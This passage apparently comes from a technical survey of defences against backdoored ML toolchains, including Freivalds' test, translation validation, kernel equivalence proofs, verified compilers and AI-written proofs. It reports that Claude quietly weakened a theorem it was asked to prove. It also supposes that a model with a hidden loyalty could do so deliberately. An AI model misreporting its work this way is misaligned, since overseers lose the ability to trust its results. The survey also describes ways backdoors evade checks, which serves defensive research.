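Their version of the test needs exact arithmetic, so they multiplied every weight and input by 256 and rounded to whole numbers, which lowered accuracy by less than 0.5%. They ran the test twice per layer, with about a million possible values for each random number. In a network with 50 layers, the chance that any wrong result goes undetected is less than one in 22 billion. The system handled 6 to 20 times as many images per second as the protected processor could alone. An unchecked graphics chip was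 at least 50 times as fast as that processor, so the protection still reduced the chip's speed by more than half.

The test suits kernel libraries particularly well because it runs on the model's real inputs, so nobody has to find a backdoor's trigger in advance. When someone uses the trigger, the library returns a wrong product, which fails the check.

A tampered framework or model compiler would pass this test, however. The operations that ImpNet adds to a model, or an altered loss calculation, can consist entirely of correct arithmetic. The test only shows that the chip correctly performed the calculation it was given, even if the tool gave it the wrong one.

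The saving also depends on the size of the job. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports that ten repetitions of the check added 0.48% to the time an H100 chip took to multiply 32,768 by 32,768 matrices. For small matrices, the check can take longer than the multiplication. When a model generates an answer for a single user, it mostly multiplies a matrix by one vector at a time, and *Maverick* (2026) points out that the basic test saves nothing in that case.

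Tramèr and Boneh had already shown how to check a layer's output without repeating the full multiplication, provided the model's weights stay fixed. If a layer should compute y = xW, the tester picks a secret vector s, calculates Ws once, and then checks each output by comparing y·s with x·(Ws). For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, each check takes 8,192 multiplications instead of nearly 17 million. Tramèr and Boneh left training as an open problem, partly because the weights change at every step, which means recalculating Ws each time, and partly because the weights vary too much in size for their simple rounding.

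*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes that an outside auditor can't run the test with only a published hash of the weights, and needs either the weights themselves or some other kind of proof.

### What rounding does to the guarantee

In floating-point arithmetic, A(Br) and Cr usually differ slightly even when the library hasn't been tampered with, because the two calculations round at different points. Converting everything to whole numbers isn't always practical. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) gives the example of attention, where an exponential function produces floating-point numbers that feed into the next matrix product. The paper's system instead draws r from a bell curve and accepts small differences.

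*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) describes a system that sets such a tolerance by measuring how much rounding error correct products leave on a particular chip. In one test the limit was about 0.0006, and a corrupted product left a difference of 0.002, so the system rejected it. *TAO* (2025) describes separate limits for each operation in a model.

The test is equally likely to catch a tiny error and a huge one if the arithmetic is exact, but if the test allows a tolerance, an attacker can keep errors below the limit. It is unclear whether a tampered kernel could do much harm with such small errors. Chen and colleagues' compiler attack turned differences of less than a millionth into a wrong answer, but only because they had trained the model's weights to amplify them. An attacker who controlled just the kernel library would have to find a model that happened to amplify the errors.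 An attacker has more room during training, because small errors can add up over many steps and the 16-bit format that companies commonly use rounds more coarsely.

### Proving that two programs compute the same function

Translation validation can show whether a tool requested the right calculation, which Freivalds' test can't. After each compilation, a separate program tries to prove that the compiler's output computes the same function as its input. Each proof covers only one compilation, so the tester has to repeat the check every time, but the method works even if the compiler is closed-source, buggy or malicious.

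In the toy example from Chen and colleagues, a compiler replaces ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 with 0.1x + 0.2. A validator treats x as a symbol, subtracts one expression from the other and simplifies the difference to zero, which proves that they are equal for every x. If the compiler had added 5 whenever x was 7.31, random tests would almost certainly miss it, but the difference would no longer be zero everywhere. In principle, translation validation is therefore a much better defence against ImpNet than testing the model's answers, because a proof covers every input, including the trigger, without anyone having to guess it.

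*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to check how a framework divides training among thousands of chips. It compared the plan for one training step with the same step on a single imaginary chip. Proving the two equivalent for billions of weights at once would be infeasible, so the program divides the model into stages, proves each one separately, and shrinks the matrices. Every entry in a matrix product follows the same formula, and Lu and colleagues proved that if two plans agree on suitably small matrices, they agree on large ones.

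*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) presents a faster program, Scalify, which checks graphs generated by the XLA compiler.

| Model | TrainVerify | Scalify |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 or 3.1, 8 billion weights | 0.2 hours | 48 seconds |
| Llama 3 or 3.1, 70 billion | 2.4 hours | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| Llama 3 or 3.1, 405 billion | 8 hours | 2 minutes 37 seconds |
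| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 9 hours | – |

The times aren't directly comparable, because TrainVerify's largest plan covered a full training step on 8,192 chips, while Scalify's graphs came from machines with 32 processor cores. The Scalify paper says that TrainVerify takes days on the 405-billion-parameter model, but Lu and colleagues measured eight hours. Either time is short compared with the weeks or months of training that follow.

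Lu and colleagues also recreated 14 real bugs from three training systems, and their program found each one within a minute. They don't try to prove anything about the kernels, the libraries that pass data between chips, memory handling, or rounding. They also assume the chips will run the plan the program checked, but a tampered framework could give the program one plan and run another.

Another weakness of TrainVerify as a defence against tampering is that it gets both the plan and the single-chip version from the same framework, nnScaler. If a tampered nnScaler added the same operation to both, they would still match, just as two compilers match after the same tampered strip program has processed them. A tester could avoid this by deriving the single-chip version with different software.

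*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) compares versions of a model from two separate frameworks, Transformers and vLLM. Its program, Emerge, found 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new ones. But vLLM performs attention in one large kernel whose internals Emerge can't inspect, so Emerge only tests that kernel with random inputs. It would probably miss a backdoor there with a rare trigger.

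### Looking inside the kernels

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) describes Volta, the first program that can prove two GPU kernels equivalent. Volta took less than three minutes on each of the paper's examples, which included matrix multiplication and attention.

In *Racer*, Vu and Tan (2026) applied a similar method to 2,408 kernels from 41 software projects. Their program proved 70.5% of the kernels equivalent to a reference version in at least one configuration, with no sign of a bug in any other configuration. It also led them to 82 bugs, 76 of them previously unknown. Six of the bugs caused errors smaller than the tolerance of ordinary tests. In one of these, a kernel had to recover a number v from the stored value 1/√(v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant. It added ε at the end instead of subtracting it, so every result was too large by 2ε.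 An attacker could hide a deliberate error in the same way, and a proof would expose it.

The proofs cover particular matrix sizes and settings, and they extend only to PTX, the intermediate code that NVIDIA's ptxas turns into machine code, so a tampered ptxas could still add a backdoor. Racer also could not analyse 20.7% of the kernels, in some cases because they contain branches that depend on the data, which a backdoor's trigger might well need. A cautious tester would treat every unanalysed kernel as a failure, but would then have to reject or inspect about one kernel in five.

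Volta, Racer and TrainVerify all treat numbers as exact. This lets them ignore harmless rounding differences from regrouped additions, but they can't detect an attack that works through rounding, such as Chen and colleagues' compiler attack.

### Compilers with a proof

A verified compiler comes with one proof that covers all its outputs, whereas translation validation needs a new proof for each output. The best-known verified compilers are CompCert, which compiles C, and CakeML, which compiles a version of the programming language ML. CompCert's theorem states that if the source program has a well-defined meaning and the compiler produces assembly code, that code behaves in a way the source allows. CakeML's proof extends to machine code.

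| | CompCert | CakeML |
|---|---|---|
| Program that checks the proof | Rocq, formerly Coq | HOL4 |
| Where the proof ends | Assembly code | Machine code |
| Tools that people still have to trust | The proof checker, the software that turns the proved compiler into an executable, the assembler and the linker | The proof checker, the linker, and a small amount of code for reading and writing files |
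| Other assumptions | The formal descriptions of C and the processor are right, and the operating system and hardware work properly | The same for ML |

A proof like this complements DDC, which can't detect a malicious line in a compiler's source code. The proof would fail if a malicious line in the parts of the compiler it covers changed the meaning of compiled programs.

CompCert's proof is about its source code, so a tampered OCaml compiler could still carry out a trusting-trust attack by adding a backdoor when it builds the executable. CakeML's developers closed this gap by running their compiler on its own source code inside HOL4, which produced the compiler's machine code and a theorem that this code correctly implements the source. An attacker would have to tamper with HOL4, the software that runs it, or something that handles the machine code later.

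A verified compiler can serve as the trusted compiler in a DDC test, as Wheeler suggested, but it doesn't directly expose a compromised tool. No comparable proof exists for an entire ML toolchain. Lu and colleagues consider such a proof impractical because the toolchain changes so quickly and has so many parts, some of which depend on closed code from chip makers.

### Proofs written by AI

AI may greatly reduce the work of writing such proofs. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 prove the correctness of one step of CertiCoq, a compiler for programs written in Rocq. Experts had needed several months to prove a closely related step by hand. Claude wrote a proof of about 7,800 lines in roughly 96 hours, with occasional guidance and the experts' proof as a template. The proof covers only programs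 that eventually finish.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, without human help, proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a system for reasoning about concurrent programs. People had already proved these lemmas, so the model may have seen some of the proofs in training. It also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet ported to Lean, another proof checker.

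A proof checker examines every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it, but someone still has to read the theorem to confirm that it states the intended claim. When Claude got stuck on one part of the CertiCoq proof, it quietly weakened the statement it was supposed to prove. Paraskevopoulou discovered this only when a later theorem needed the stronger version. A model with a hidden loyalty could weaken a statement on purpose, and the checker would accept any valid proof of the weaker version.

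### Correct tools and harmful weights

Each of these methods checks the tool's output against its input, but doesn't check the input itself. Freivalds' test checks that C is the product of A and B, but if A holds weights with a backdoor, the correct product passes the backdoor on. Emerge matches the weights that two frameworks have loaded, but doesn't check where they came from. TrainVerify can prove that a training plan for 8,192 chips is equivalent to the single-chip version, but if 250 of the training documents are poisoned, a model trained either way can learn a backdoor.

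Quantizers are even harder to check because they are supposed to change the function a model computes, so a tester cannot prove that the original and quantized models are equivalent. The tester can prove only that the quantizer rounded each weight by the published rule. The checkpoints that Egashira and colleagues prepared would pass that check, since they turn harmful when the quantizer follows its rule.
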